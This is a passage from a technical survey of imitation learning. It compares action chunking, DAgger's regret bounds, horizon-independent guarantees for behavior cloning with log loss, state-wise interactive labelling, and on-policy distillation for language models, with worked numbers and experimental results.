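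Chunking can do harm in an unstable system. Zhang and colleagues found it "disastrous" for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For unstable systems, they propose adding random noise to the expert's actions in some episodes while recording the actions the expert intended, so that the data include the expert's corrections of small deviations. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert stabilises the system, the ratio of the error to the training error then grows at most linearly with the horizon, where the training error is measured on an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed episodes. On HalfCheetah, adding noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

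### Why does chunking help real robots?

Nearly all large robot policies now use action chunking, but that doesn't show that exponential error growth held the earlier ones back. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with a "delayed" policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on an observation from k steps earlier.

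Lazzati and colleagues assume that a change in the state or action changes the next state by at most the same amount, and that policies and rewards are no more sensitive than this. A deviation can still double at each step, because it affects the next state both directly and through the learner's response. Over H steps, a copying error of ε can therefore cause a policy that acts on the current state to lose on the order of 2^H × ε in the worst case. With chunks of k actions, the bound is on the order of (k + 1)^(H/k) × ε. For H = 100, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about 4 million with k = 20, and to 2,601 with k = 50. Policies that act on delayed observations have the same bound, so the benefit comes from using older observations, which have had less time to drift, rather than from making fewer decisions. For robots whose actions are target positions, Lazzati and colleagues give much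 smaller factors of H² for single actions and H²/k for chunked or delayed ones.

They then trained policies on human demonstrations of simulated manipulation tasks. Libero-90 is a collection of 90 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, while Square and Tool Hang are single tasks from another benchmark. The success rates were:

| Policy | Libero-90 | Square | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action, current observation | 68.9% | 69.0% | 28.0% |
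| Chunks | 89.2% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Random delay at each step | 93.6% | 82.4% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay is enough on Libero-90 but not on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to the chunked policy learning to predict the same action from observations of different ages, which makes it work like a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. Choosing the delay at random uses all of these predictors and recovers most of the gain. Tests with a real robot arm on three tasks gave similar results. These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second, and delayed policies no longer matched chunking at 50 to 60 actions per second.

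Another part of the explanation is that human demonstrators act on memory as well as on what they currently see. In one Libero task, they pause for several steps when they reach a drawer handle, then start to pull. A policy whose only input is the current observation has no record of how long it has waited, so it can't reproduce the pause however many demonstrations it is trained on. A policy that predicts a chunk of several actions at once can reproduce it, because one chunk can contain the whole pause.

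Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that this is the main reason for chunking. They trained policies that saw only the two latest camera frames on four simulated tasks. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often when the robot carried out several actions before looking again, while those trained on demonstrations from experts that used no memory did best with one action at a time. When they added pauses and hidden plans to such an expert on a furniture-assembly task, longer chunks again worked better.

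Giving the policy more memory improved its success rate. With 1,000 demonstrations of the furniture task, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded 93.2% of the time, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, success rose from 75% (15 of 20 trials) with two frames and eight actions to 90% (18 of 20) with eight frames and two actions, though this difference could be due to chance.

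Zhang and colleagues had found that chunking also helped with a memoryless expert on Tool Hang, which seems to contradict this. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small number of demonstrations may have increased the compounding error. In their furniture task, even the copy of a memoryless expert did best with chunks of four actions when it was trained on only 100 demonstrations, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more. Three rounds of additional expert corrections made little difference to the best chunk length. So compounding error can matter a good deal when data are scarce, but the advantage of chunking over single actions does not measure it.

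## What does DAgger guarantee, and against which comparator?

Behavior cloning trains the learner only on situations that the expert reaches. DAgger (dataset aggregation) has the expert label the situations that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues proved in 2011 that the bound on regret to the expert then grows with the horizon H instead of H². The linear bound holds only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and some policy in the class agrees with the expert almost everywhere the learner goes.

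### The algorithm

DAgger replaced forward training, which Ross and Bagnell had proposed a year earlier. Forward training learns a separate policy for each step of the episode. The expert first chooses actions for the starting situations, and the learner trains a policy for step 1 on those choices. The learner then plays step 1 with that policy, the expert chooses actions for the situations that follow, the learner trains a policy for step 2, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the situations in which it will be used. But a 300-step game needs 300 policies, trained one after another, and the learner can't play a whole game until the last one is trained.

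DAgger trains a single policy for all steps:

1. Record some episodes of the expert playing and train a policy on them. (This is behavior cloning.)
2. Let the current policy play new episodes.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each situation of those episodes.
4. Add these situations and answers to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
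6. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

If the learner's kart drifts towards the edge of the track, for example, the new data will include the expert's label for that state, which is to steer back. The label is only recorded and the learner keeps driving, so the expert also labels the states that the mistake leads to.

Early policies can be so poor that most of the situations they reach are irrelevant once the policy improves. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert choose the action with some probability in each round. The average of this probability over all rounds must go to zero as the number of rounds grows. In the simplest version, the expert acts only in the first round.

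In DAgger, the expert must give H answers per episode. In STAGGER, a variant in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), the expert answers queries about individual states instead. On-policy distillation, in which a small language model writes text and learns from a larger model's corrections, works much like DAgger.

### From low regret to one good policy

A policy's error rate is the share of situations in which it disagrees with the expert. In each round, the learner's current policy determines which situations come up. ε_N is the lowest error rate on these situations, averaged over all N rounds, that any single policy in the class achieves. The comparator is therefore the best fixed policy in hindsight, scored on situations that the learner's successive policies produced.

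Suppose the learner's policies had error rates of 9%, 4%, 2%, 3% and 2% over five rounds, an average of 4%. In hindsight, the best fixed policy would have disagreed with the expert in 1% of the situations from those rounds, so ε_N is 0.01 and the average regret is 0.03. With a no-regret algorithm, the learner's average error rate falls to ε_N or lower as N grows.

The smallest of several numbers is at most their average, so at least one of the N policies has an error rate of at most ε_N plus the average regret. Each policy's error rate is measured in the round when that policy was in control, so it reflects the situations the policy creates when it acts alone. (If the expert took some of the actions, the proof adds a correction that disappears as N grows.) Behavior cloning has no such guarantee for the situations its policy creates. Ross and colleagues note that a developer who can't tell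 which policy is best can pick one of the N at random, and the same bound then holds on average.

In each round, DAgger picks the policy that best fits all earlier data. This is follow-the-leader, the strategy that fails on alternating outcomes. Ross and colleagues rule out such failures by assuming that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that, as a function of the policy's parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. One more round of data then can't move the best-fitting policy very far, and the average regret over N rounds shrinks roughly as 1/N. Other no-regret algorithms, such as exponential weights, can replace follow-the-leader.

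The error rate is not convex, because it jumps when a policy switches from one action to another. Training therefore minimises a smoother surrogate loss, and the theorem applies only if this loss is never smaller than the error rate. ε_N is then the lowest average surrogate loss of any policy in the class, which can be well above the lowest error rate in the class.

### From disagreement to lost value

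How much an error can reduce value depends on recoverability, μ, which is the most value that one wrong action can lose if the expert plays the rest of the episode.

In the combination lock, a wrong action loses the whole reward no matter who acts afterwards, so μ is as large as the total reward. On a wide road, a good driver may need only a second or two to get back in lane after a wrong turn of the wheel, so μ may be small. If the effect of a mistake starts at one point and halves at every step under the expert's control, μ is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If the effect shrinks by only 10% per step, μ can be as high as 10. When the reward is one point for each step on which the learner agrees with the expert, μ is 1.

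μ depends on the expert as well as on the task. A driver who has never learned to get off the verge gives a larger μ than one who has, even if both stay in the middle of the road when they drive themselves. The learner's own ability to recover doesn't enter into μ at all. It affects only the error rate, because a learner that can't recover will keep disagreeing with the expert.

The proof that an error rate of ε costs at most μHε points hands control to the expert one step earlier at a time:

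1. Start with an episode that the learner plays from beginning to end. Its expected score is J(learner).
2. Let the expert take over for the last step. Nothing before that step changes, so the score can improve only if the two would act differently there, and then by at most μ. The expected gain is at most μ × ε_H, where ε_H is the learner's error rate at step H.
3. Let the expert take over one step earlier, at step H − 1. The only new choice is the action at that step, since the expert plays the last step either way. The expected gain is at most μ × ε_(H−1).
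4. Continue until the expert plays the whole episode, for an expected score of J(expert).
5. Add up the gains: J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ μ × (ε_1 + … + ε_H) = μHε.

The learner plays the steps before the handover, so every error rate in the sum refers to situations that the learner reaches. In this proof every error counts for at most μ, whereas the proof for behavior cloning counts only the first error but assumes it could ruin the rest of the episode.

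For continuous actions, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, define μ as the most value lost per unit of distance between the learner's action and the expert's. The same proof then works with the average distance in place of the error rate. The exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found is consistent with this, because they assumed a small distance in the situations the expert reaches.

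Altogether, the guarantee makes three comparisons:

| What the proof bounds | Comparator | Situations in which errors count |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate of the N policies | Best fixed policy in the class, with error rate ε_N | Those that the N policies reached |
| Error rate of the best of the N policies | Average of the N policies | For each policy, those it reached itself |
| Value of the best of the N policies | Value of the expert | Those that the best of the N policies reached |

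The result, for unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds on the order of μH (leaving out logarithmic factors), is

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ μHε_N + a constant.

### The bound in numbers

With H = 100, ε_N = 0.001 and μ = 2, the main term is 0.2 points out of 100. With μ = 100 it is 10 points, the same as the H²ε bound for behavior cloning at an error rate of 0.001. Over 300 steps, the main term is 0.6 for μ = 2 and 90 for μ = 300. If the expert can't repair mistakes, labels in the learner's situations don't improve the bound. (*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* proves that one variant of DAgger needs no more data than behavior cloning even then.)

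*How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), which reviews these bounds, describes DAgger as solving the problem of compounding error by replacing H² with μH. This is too generous, because H² multiplies ε, the error rate in the expert's situations, while μH multiplies ε_N, the error rate in the learner's. The learner's situations are often stranger and more varied, so a class that fits the expert's behaviour well on a clean lap may fit it badly near the edge of the track. With H = 100, μ = 2, ε = 0.001 and ε_N = 0.05, behavior cloning's H²ε and DAgger's main term, μHε_N, are both 10 points. Both bounds are also only upper limits, so the policy with the smaller bound isn't necessarily better.

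The constant in the bound also takes a lot of work to reach. For μ = 2 and H = 100, the theorem asks for some 200 rounds, before constants and logarithms, each with unlimited data. With finite data, Ross and colleagues add a sampling error of

√(2 ln(1/δ) / number of episodes)

to the error rate, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. To keep this term from adding more than one point to the bound at δ = 5%, the learner needs about 240,000 episodes, or 24 million answers from the expert. Ross and colleagues expect that a sharper analysis would bring the number of episodes down from the order of H² to roughly the order of H. No human would label 24 million situations, though a planning program might.

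### Where does a small ε_N come from?

The theorem doesn't show that ε_N is small. Ross and colleagues get a small value by assuming that, whatever situations come up, some policy in the class has a low error rate on them. Li and Zhang point out that ε_N depends on the particular run, because each policy the learner tries changes the situations in the average. They add that a designer usually has little control over ε_N. The designer can estimate it after the run from the training error on the collected data, but can't know it when choosing the class.

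Under realizability, the expert's own policy is in the class. If the expert also always takes the same action in the same situation, the lowest error rate in the class is zero on any set of situations, because that policy always matches the expert's actions. The remaining question is how fast the learner's error rate falls with more data.

In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues construct a learner for tasks with a limited number of states, S. After N episodes, its expected error rate in the situations it reaches is at most on the order of S/N, so its regret to the expert is at most on the order of μHS/N. With 1,000 states, 100,000 episodes, H = 100 and μ = 2, these bounds are an error rate of 1% and a loss of 2 points, up to a constant factor. They also prove that no interactive learner can do better in the worst case,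 apart from logarithmic factors.

For larger problems, Foster and colleagues give a version of DAgger's bound that depends on the size of the class instead of the number of states. If the class has K policies, one of which is the expert's, the regret to the expert after n episodes is at most on the order of

μH × ln K / n.

With the same H and μ, a class of a million policies and 10,000 episodes give a bound of about 0.28 points, again up to a constant. Foster and colleagues know of no interactive method with a better bound for finite classes in general. Without realizability, ε_N may stay large however much data the learner collects, as ε_class may in the bound for AggreVaTe.

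### Low regret is not automatic

The original theorem doesn't explain why DAgger often works with neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022) offer a different explanation in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning*. If the policy class contains the expert and each round of training finds the best fit exactly, DAgger's total regret stays below a constant no matter how many rounds it runs.

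The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data in each round. After the first round, the learner has seen every possible starting situation and copies the expert in each. In the next round it reaches the situations that follow the expert's first action, and learns to copy the expert there too. After at most H rounds it makes no errors. Behavior cloning would also copy the expert perfectly under these assumptions, since it too would have unlimited data and a policy class that contains the expert. The result shows that DAgger's regret can be low without convexity, but not that DAgger is better than learning from recorded demonstrations.

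When the policy class does not contain the expert, DAgger's policy can oscillate from round to round. Lavington and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world where the expert's answers change between rounds. DAgger keeps adapting to answers that are about to change, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, N. Penalizing large changes to the policy limits this growth to about √N when the loss is smooth and convex. In their experiments on simulated robots and video games, versions with such a penalty often did better than plain DAgger.

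*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proves that when the algorithm counts errors directly instead of using a convex substitute, no learner that picks its policies from the class, even at random, can guarantee low regret in every task. The usual guarantees for exponential weights don't apply, because the situations in a round depend on which policy the learner has just picked.

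For example, suppose policy A goes left at the start and policy B goes right. After going left, A is always wrong and B is always correct. After going right, the reverse is true. Whichever policy the learner picks, it is wrong in at least 99 of the 100 steps. But over the situations from all the rounds, one of the two policies is wrong at most half the time. The learner's regret is therefore at least 0.49 per round, however many rounds there are.

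Li and Zhang's remedy is to choose between the policies anew at every step. In the example, a learner that tosses a coin at each step is wrong half the time. A and B are wrong about as often in the same situations, so the learner has almost no regret. It still disagrees with the expert in about half of situations, because ε_N is about 0.5.

Their later paper develops this into a practical method, Bootstrap-DAgger, which trains several policies on random resamples of the data and picks one at each step. It beat DAgger and behavior cloning on several simulated robots.

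### The best policy in hindsight can be the wrong one

The comparator in ε_N is the policy that agrees most often with the expert, which isn't always the policy with the highest value. Li and Zhang illustrate this with a skiing lesson, based on an example from an anonymous reviewer of their 2023 paper.

Suppose an expert takes a fast, difficult slope, and the learner's class contains only two policies. The cautious policy turns onto an easy slope at the first step. The ambitious policy follows the expert onto the difficult slope, makes a mistake at the second step and crashes. Over 100 steps, with at most one point per step, the expert scores 100, the cautious policy 99 and the ambitious policy 1.

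DAgger, like any no-regret algorithm, must end up choosing the ambitious policy almost every time. Both policies make the same mistake at the top of the difficult slope, so they differ only in the first action, where the ambitious policy agrees with the expert. It therefore has the lower error rate in every round, whichever policy was in control. The ambitious policy's regret is 99 points relative to the expert and 98 relative to the better policy in the class.

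The guarantee still holds. The ambitious policy disagrees with the expert at one step in 100, so ε_N is 0.01. A mistake on the difficult slope loses 99 points even if the expert takes over, so μ is 99. The main term is then 99 × 100 × 0.01 = 99 points, exactly what the learner loses. The loss is large despite an error rate of only 1% because the error comes where it does the most harm.

Replacing the error rate with the value lost by each action doesn't help in this example. If the expert takes over after the first step, the cautious policy loses one point at that step and the ambitious policy loses nothing. This calculation assumes the expert takes over, so it leaves out the important fact that the learner can't ski the difficult slope as the expert does.

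Dynamic regret uses a different comparator, the best policy for each round separately. A policy chosen for one round can fit that round's situations at least as well as a policy chosen for all rounds, so the error that the policy class makes unavoidable is no larger. But Li and Zhang's 2022 paper shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm in their framework can guarantee low dynamic regret in general.

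### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three tasks. One was the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a human. The learner was a linear function of a 25 × 19-pixel version of the screen. The track floats in space, so a kart that misses a bend falls off, and the game puts it back in the middle of the track. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

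With behavior cloning, the learner didn't fall less often as it received more laps, because the human's laps were all alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that randomly mixes policies from different rounds, the learner still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. The learner trained and raced on the same track, so this experiment doesn't measure how well it would race on another.

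In Super Mario Bros., where the planning program was the expert, each method received 5,000 labelled situations per round for 20 rounds. Behavior cloning stopped improving early, largely because Mario got stuck against obstacles that the planner always jumped from further away. With DAgger, Mario eventually learned to get free. His average distance, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300, was 2,980 when the planner played only in the first round and 3,030 when its share of the actions halved each round. Reducing the planner's share by only 10% per round slowed learning.

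DAgger beat behavior cloning, but if the near-optimal planner it imitated finished almost every stage, DAgger's regret to that planner was still about 1,200, or more than a quarter of the distance. This is probably because four linear classifiers couldn't reproduce the planner's decisions, so ε_N was not small. Twenty rounds are also far fewer than the theorem requires for a game of up to 300 steps.

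The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words letter by letter, with the correct letter as the expert's action. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when training always used the correct previous letter. DAgger, which trained on the classifier's own earlier guesses, reached 85.5%, though an older method called SEARN did about as well. A wrong letter loses one point and the expert reads the rest correctly, so μ is 1, the most favourable case for DAgger. But the words average only about eight letters, so errors have little chance to compound.

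## Is correction by the expert really better than recorded demonstrations?

The H²ε bound for behavior cloning and the μHε_N bound for DAgger suggest that correction by the expert is much better than recordings. In 2024, however, Foster and colleagues proved that behavior cloning with log loss has a bound that doesn't contain H, provided that the policy class includes the expert and the total reward has a fixed limit. They also proved that no interactive method can do better on every class of policies. Later work has looked for the advantage of correction elsewhere, for example in the effort each label takes or in the expert's random errors.

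### Hellinger distance

The new analysis compares whole episodes instead of single actions. A policy and an environment together give every possible episode a probability. If an episode has probability p under the expert and q under the learner, the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies is

D² = sum over all episodes of (√p − √q)².

It is 0 when the two policies produce the same episodes equally often, and 2 when they have no episode in common.

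Suppose the environment and the expert are both deterministic, so the expert always produces the same episode. If a learner reproduces this episode 90% of the time, its total variation distance from the expert is 0.1 and D² is 0.103. But if the expert turns left 50% of the time and the learner 60%, the total variation distance is again 0.1 and D² is only 0.01. A small D² therefore puts a much tighter limit on the total variation distance when the expert is deterministic than when it randomises.

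### Why log loss estimates whole episodes

Under log loss, a learner that gave the expert's action 50% probability loses 0.69, and one that gave it 1% loses 4.6. Behavior cloning picks the policy with the smallest total loss over all recorded steps.

The probability of an episode is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each new state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the environment's terms are the same for every policy. The policy with the smallest total log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded episodes most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. This way, the learner estimates the distribution of whole episodes without knowing how the environment works.

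Standard theory then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ) / n,

where K is the number of policies in the class and n the number of recorded episodes. This holds if the expert is one of the K policies, and the length of the episodes doesn't matter.

### From episodes to reward

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 4R × D²,

where R is the largest total reward an episode can have. The proof counts episodes in which the two policies disagree at least once.

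1. Let the expert play, and check at each step what the learner would have done. If the learner would have agreed throughout, it would have earned the same reward. Otherwise it loses at most R. Regret is therefore at most R times the probability of at least one disagreement.
2. Now let the learner play and check what the expert would have done. The probability of at least one disagreement is the same as before, because with the same luck both policies pass through the same states until they first disagree.
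3. A deterministic expert never produces an episode in which the learner departed from its choices. Such episodes have p = 0, so they add their full probability under the learner to D². (The constant 4 in the theorem is therefore generous.)

The symmetry in step 2 removes the extra factor of H. In the junction example, the learner's error rate per step is 0.001 in the expert's episodes but could be as high as 0.1 in its own episodes, because on the wrong road it may err at every step. The share of episodes with at least one error is 10% in both cases.

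The improvement is in how many demonstrations it takes to avoid a mistake. The mistake itself still loses the junction learner 10 points. In the older argument, n demonstrations reduce the error rate per step to about ln K / n, so the share of episodes with an error could be up to H times as large. In fact, that share is also only about ln K / n. This is easy to check when all the policies are deterministic. A policy that departs from the expert in a share s of episodes matches all n recordings with probability (1 − s)^n. With a million policies and 10,000 recordings, the probability that at least one policy with s above 0.17% matches all the recordings is less than 5%.

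The same check shows that log loss isn't always necessary. Foster and colleagues prove that counting errors gives the same rate if every policy in the class is deterministic and training finds one with no errors on the recordings. If training leaves an average error of ε per step, the guarantee from counting errors returns to the order of RHε, whereas an excess log loss of ε per episode contributes only on the order of Rε. Part of that difference comes from the units, since the first ε is an average per step and the second is a total for the episode. A clearer advantage of log loss is that it also works for policies that randomise.

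### The bound in numbers

Putting the two results together, Foster and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R × ln(2K/δ) / n.

With R = 100, a class of a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 1.4 points out of 100. With a billion policies, it rises to 1.95. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the bound is the same for 100 steps as for 10,000. If each step can earn a point, R grows with the episode length H, and the bound for 1,000 steps is 14 points out of 1,000.

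For the same class, with μ = 2 and H = 100, DAgger's bound of μH × ln K / n is 0.28 points and the bound for cloning is 0.14, ignoring constants in both. DAgger's bound is smaller only if μ is less than R/H. In a task with one point per step, this means that a wrong action must lose less than one point.

This is compatible with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues that a loss on the order of H² is unavoidable in the worst case. Their expert may follow a separate rule at each step, and the second factor of H comes from the larger policy class this creates. If there are 1,000 possible rules for each of 100 steps, the class has 1,000^100 policies and ln K is 691, compared with 6.9 for a class of 1,000 policies that each use the same rule throughout. With 10,000 demonstrations and R = 100, the bound is 56 points for the larger class and 0.85 for the smaller one.

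The table gives the order of the bound for cloning in each case, without minor factors. K is the number of policies in the class, and k is the largest number of rules available at any one step.

| Expert and class | Total reward at most R | Up to one point per step (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | R × ln K / n | H × ln K / n |
| Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | H × R × ln k / n | H² × ln k / n |
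| Randomising expert, shared parameters, worst case | R × √(ln K / n) | H × √(ln K / n) |

Interaction does help in the second row, where a version of DAgger replaces R with μ. But almost all practical imitation learning uses the same neural network at every step, so Foster and colleagues consider the first row more relevant.

### When the expert randomises

If the expert randomises, halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The example with left and right turns shows why. A learner that turns left 60% of the time instead of 50% could lose up to a tenth of R, although D² is only 0.01.

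How much this matters depends on the expert's variance, σ². At each step, one can compare the value the expert expects before it draws its action with the value after the draw. Squaring the difference, averaging it and adding it up over the episode gives σ². If the expert randomises only between equally good actions, σ² is zero. The main term of the bound is on the order of

√(σ² × ln(K/δ) / n).

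For the million policies and 10,000 demonstrations above, this is about 0.4 points for σ = 10 and 2 points for σ = 50, ignoring constant factors. A second term shrinks roughly as R × ln(K/δ) / n, the same form as the bound for deterministic experts.

The variance is never larger than the variance of the expert's total reward, so this bound doesn't contain H explicitly either. But in a task with one point per step, σ can be on the order of H, and the number of demonstrations needed then grows as H². If no single action changes the expected outcome by more than a few points in either direction, the number grows only as H.

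### What no interactive method can avoid

Foster and colleagues prove that, with a deterministic expert and one point per step, every learner loses at least on the order of H/n in some task. This holds even if the expert labels every state the learner visits, μ is 1, and the learner knows how the environment works. The proof needs only two states, two actions and two policies.

The reason is the same as in Rajaraman and colleagues' construction, but here a single rare state is enough. Suppose a task starts in a common state or, with probability 1/n, in a rare one, and stays in that state for all H steps. In the rare state, one of two actions earns a point at each step. A learner that never sees the rare state in n episodes has to guess which action that is, and a wrong guess loses H points whenever the task starts there. The expected loss is therefore about 0.18 × H/n.

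For randomising experts, there is a similar lower limit on the order of σ/√n, which also applies to interactive learners.

These theorems rule out an interactive method that is better on every class of policies, but not large gains on particular classes, and Foster and colleagues construct examples of such gains. In one two-step task, the expert's first action is random in a very complicated way, while the correct response at the second step is simple. A learner that trains only on recordings and must choose a policy from the class has to imitate the complicated first step, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correct response at the second. In another example, the environment contains a state that reveals which policy the expert follows. Only an algorithm that deliberately explores benefits from this state, because the expert never visits it, so recordings don't show it, and DAgger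 doesn't search for it.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, give a more general result of this kind. Their interactive algorithm, OVI, needs a model that can represent how much reward the expert would go on to collect, but the model doesn't have to represent the expert's policy. They prove that, under the same assumption, a learner with only recordings can't avoid a dependence on the complexity of the expert's policy class.

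### Walkers, spaceships and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested how the horizon affects imitation by training networks to copy the same expert at different episode lengths. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure earns rewards for walking to the right, and Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. In each, the expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning that always took its top-ranked action, and the learner had the same design but started with random weights. Rewards were scaled so that the expert scored about 1 at every length.

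As H rose from 50 to 500, regret in Walker2d hardly changed for a given number of demonstrations. In Beamrider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples. Log loss on held-out recordings predicted the learner's reward well in Walker2d. When Foster and colleagues trained with squared error instead, some policies with nearly the same held-out error earned quite different rewards.

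In the text task, a small language model had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets, closing each in the right order. Regret did increase with H. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, which means a larger class is needed to represent the expert. As evidence, they show that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with H. In a driving game with obstacles, both complexity and regret rose only a little. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the weights is an indirect measure of complexity.

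These experiments satisfy the theorem's main assumptions almost by design, since the learner and expert share an architecture and the expert is deterministic. They are good evidence that long episodes don't have to ruin behavior cloning, but they include no interactive learner, so they can't show that correction would have been useless. In Ross and colleagues' kart-racing and Mario experiments, where DAgger clearly did better, the learners were much simpler and probably couldn't represent their experts.

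### What does a label cost?

Li and Zhang reply in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that counting episodes hides the advantage of interaction. In Foster and colleagues' comparison, an interactive expert labels all H states of an episode. Many of those labels may be redundant, and the learner can't revise its policy until it has all of them. STAGGER, short for state-wise DAgger, asks for one label at a time:

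1. The current policy plays an episode.
2. The algorithm picks one state from it at random and asks the expert what to do there.
3. It updates the policy by exponential weights with log loss, and starts again.
4. At the end, it picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random.

If the class contains a deterministic expert, the regret after M labels is at most

μH × (ln K + 2 ln(1/δ)) / M

with probability at least 1 − δ. For μ = 2, H = 100, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 labels, this is 0.4 points. The same number of labels in recorded form makes up only 100 episodes, and the bound for cloning is then 140 points out of 100, which guarantees nothing.

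Ignoring constants, cloning's bound is R/μ times as large as STAGGER's for the same number of labels. For the same budget, STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee as long as an interactive label costs less than about R/μ times as much as a recorded one. With R = 100, that limit is 50 times if μ = 2, but only 5 times if mistakes are harder to repair and μ = 20. If a player makes five decisions a second while playing but needs five seconds to judge a frozen screen, an interactive label takes 25 times as long as a recorded one. If cost is proportional to time, STAGGER has the better guarantee in the first case but not in the second.

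The result is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. In the task with a rare starting state, the state stays the same throughout an episode, so one label gives as much information as H labels. STAGGER learns from n labels what cloning learns from nH, but it still has to start n episodes before the rare state can be expected to appear. Li and Zhang don't count those episodes. That matters little for a simulated robot, but for a real car, 10,000 labels at one per episode would require 10,000 test drives.

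Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with behavior cloning on four simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) in episodes of 1,000 steps. STAGGER did at least as well with half as many labels. The gains were larger on the harder tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and for Walker2D they suggest that interaction would still be worthwhile if its labels cost three times as much. These gains are small compared with the factor of several hundred that R/μ could reach over 1,000 steps if mistakes are easy to repair. The robots also have continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

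A hybrid, WARM-STAGGER, starts with recorded demonstrations, discards every policy that contradicts them, and then asks the expert for labels. Li and Zhang illustrate its advantage with a walk along a cliff. A learner that has only corrections keeps falling off before it sees much of the path, while one that has only recordings gets stuck in a rest area that the expert never enters, because no recording shows what to do there. With a moderate number of recordings the hybrid stays on the path, and with a few labels it learns to leave the rest area. On the simulated robots, when each interactive label counted as two recorded ones, the hybrid did best if it had a suitable share of recordings.

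### Language models that learn from a teacher

The same choice arises in training language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its policy gives probabilities for the next token, an episode is one answer, and H is the answer's length. Fine-tuning a "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher" is behavior cloning with log loss. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines, explains the method and credits DAgger as an inspiration.

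The usual training signal is the reverse KL divergence, which is the average, over tokens the student writes, of

ln(student's probability / teacher's probability).

A token receives a penalty of 3.9 if the student gave it a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 1%, and no penalty if they gave it the same probability. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, when the answer was zero because the ice melts. The phrases where the student went wrong received large penalties, but the wrong final answer received none because it followed predictably from the text before it.

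If an answer is scored only as right or wrong, R is 1 regardless of its length. Foster and colleagues' theory then gives no reason to expect fine-tuning on recorded answers to get worse as answers get longer, as long as the student can represent the teacher. Yet developers have reported large gains from on-policy distillation. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model that had learned from recorded answers scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours.

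That comparison shows that learning from a teacher's judgments takes less computing power than learning from right-or-wrong rewards, but it doesn't include further training on recorded answers. Thinking Machines trained a student that scored 60% after 400,000 recorded answers and reached 70% after on-policy distillation on about 77,000 more prompts. They estimated that reaching 70% with recorded answers alone would have taken about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing power. They got the two million by extending a trend line, so the saving is an estimate.

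Controlled experiments have found less benefit from correction by the expert. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) improved a model by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original, which guaranteed that the student could represent its teacher. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown and two sets of mathematics problems, fine-tuning on recorded answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. Fine-tuning fell well short when the recorded answers came from a source the student couldn't represent, so the advantage of interaction may arise when students can't represent their teachers.

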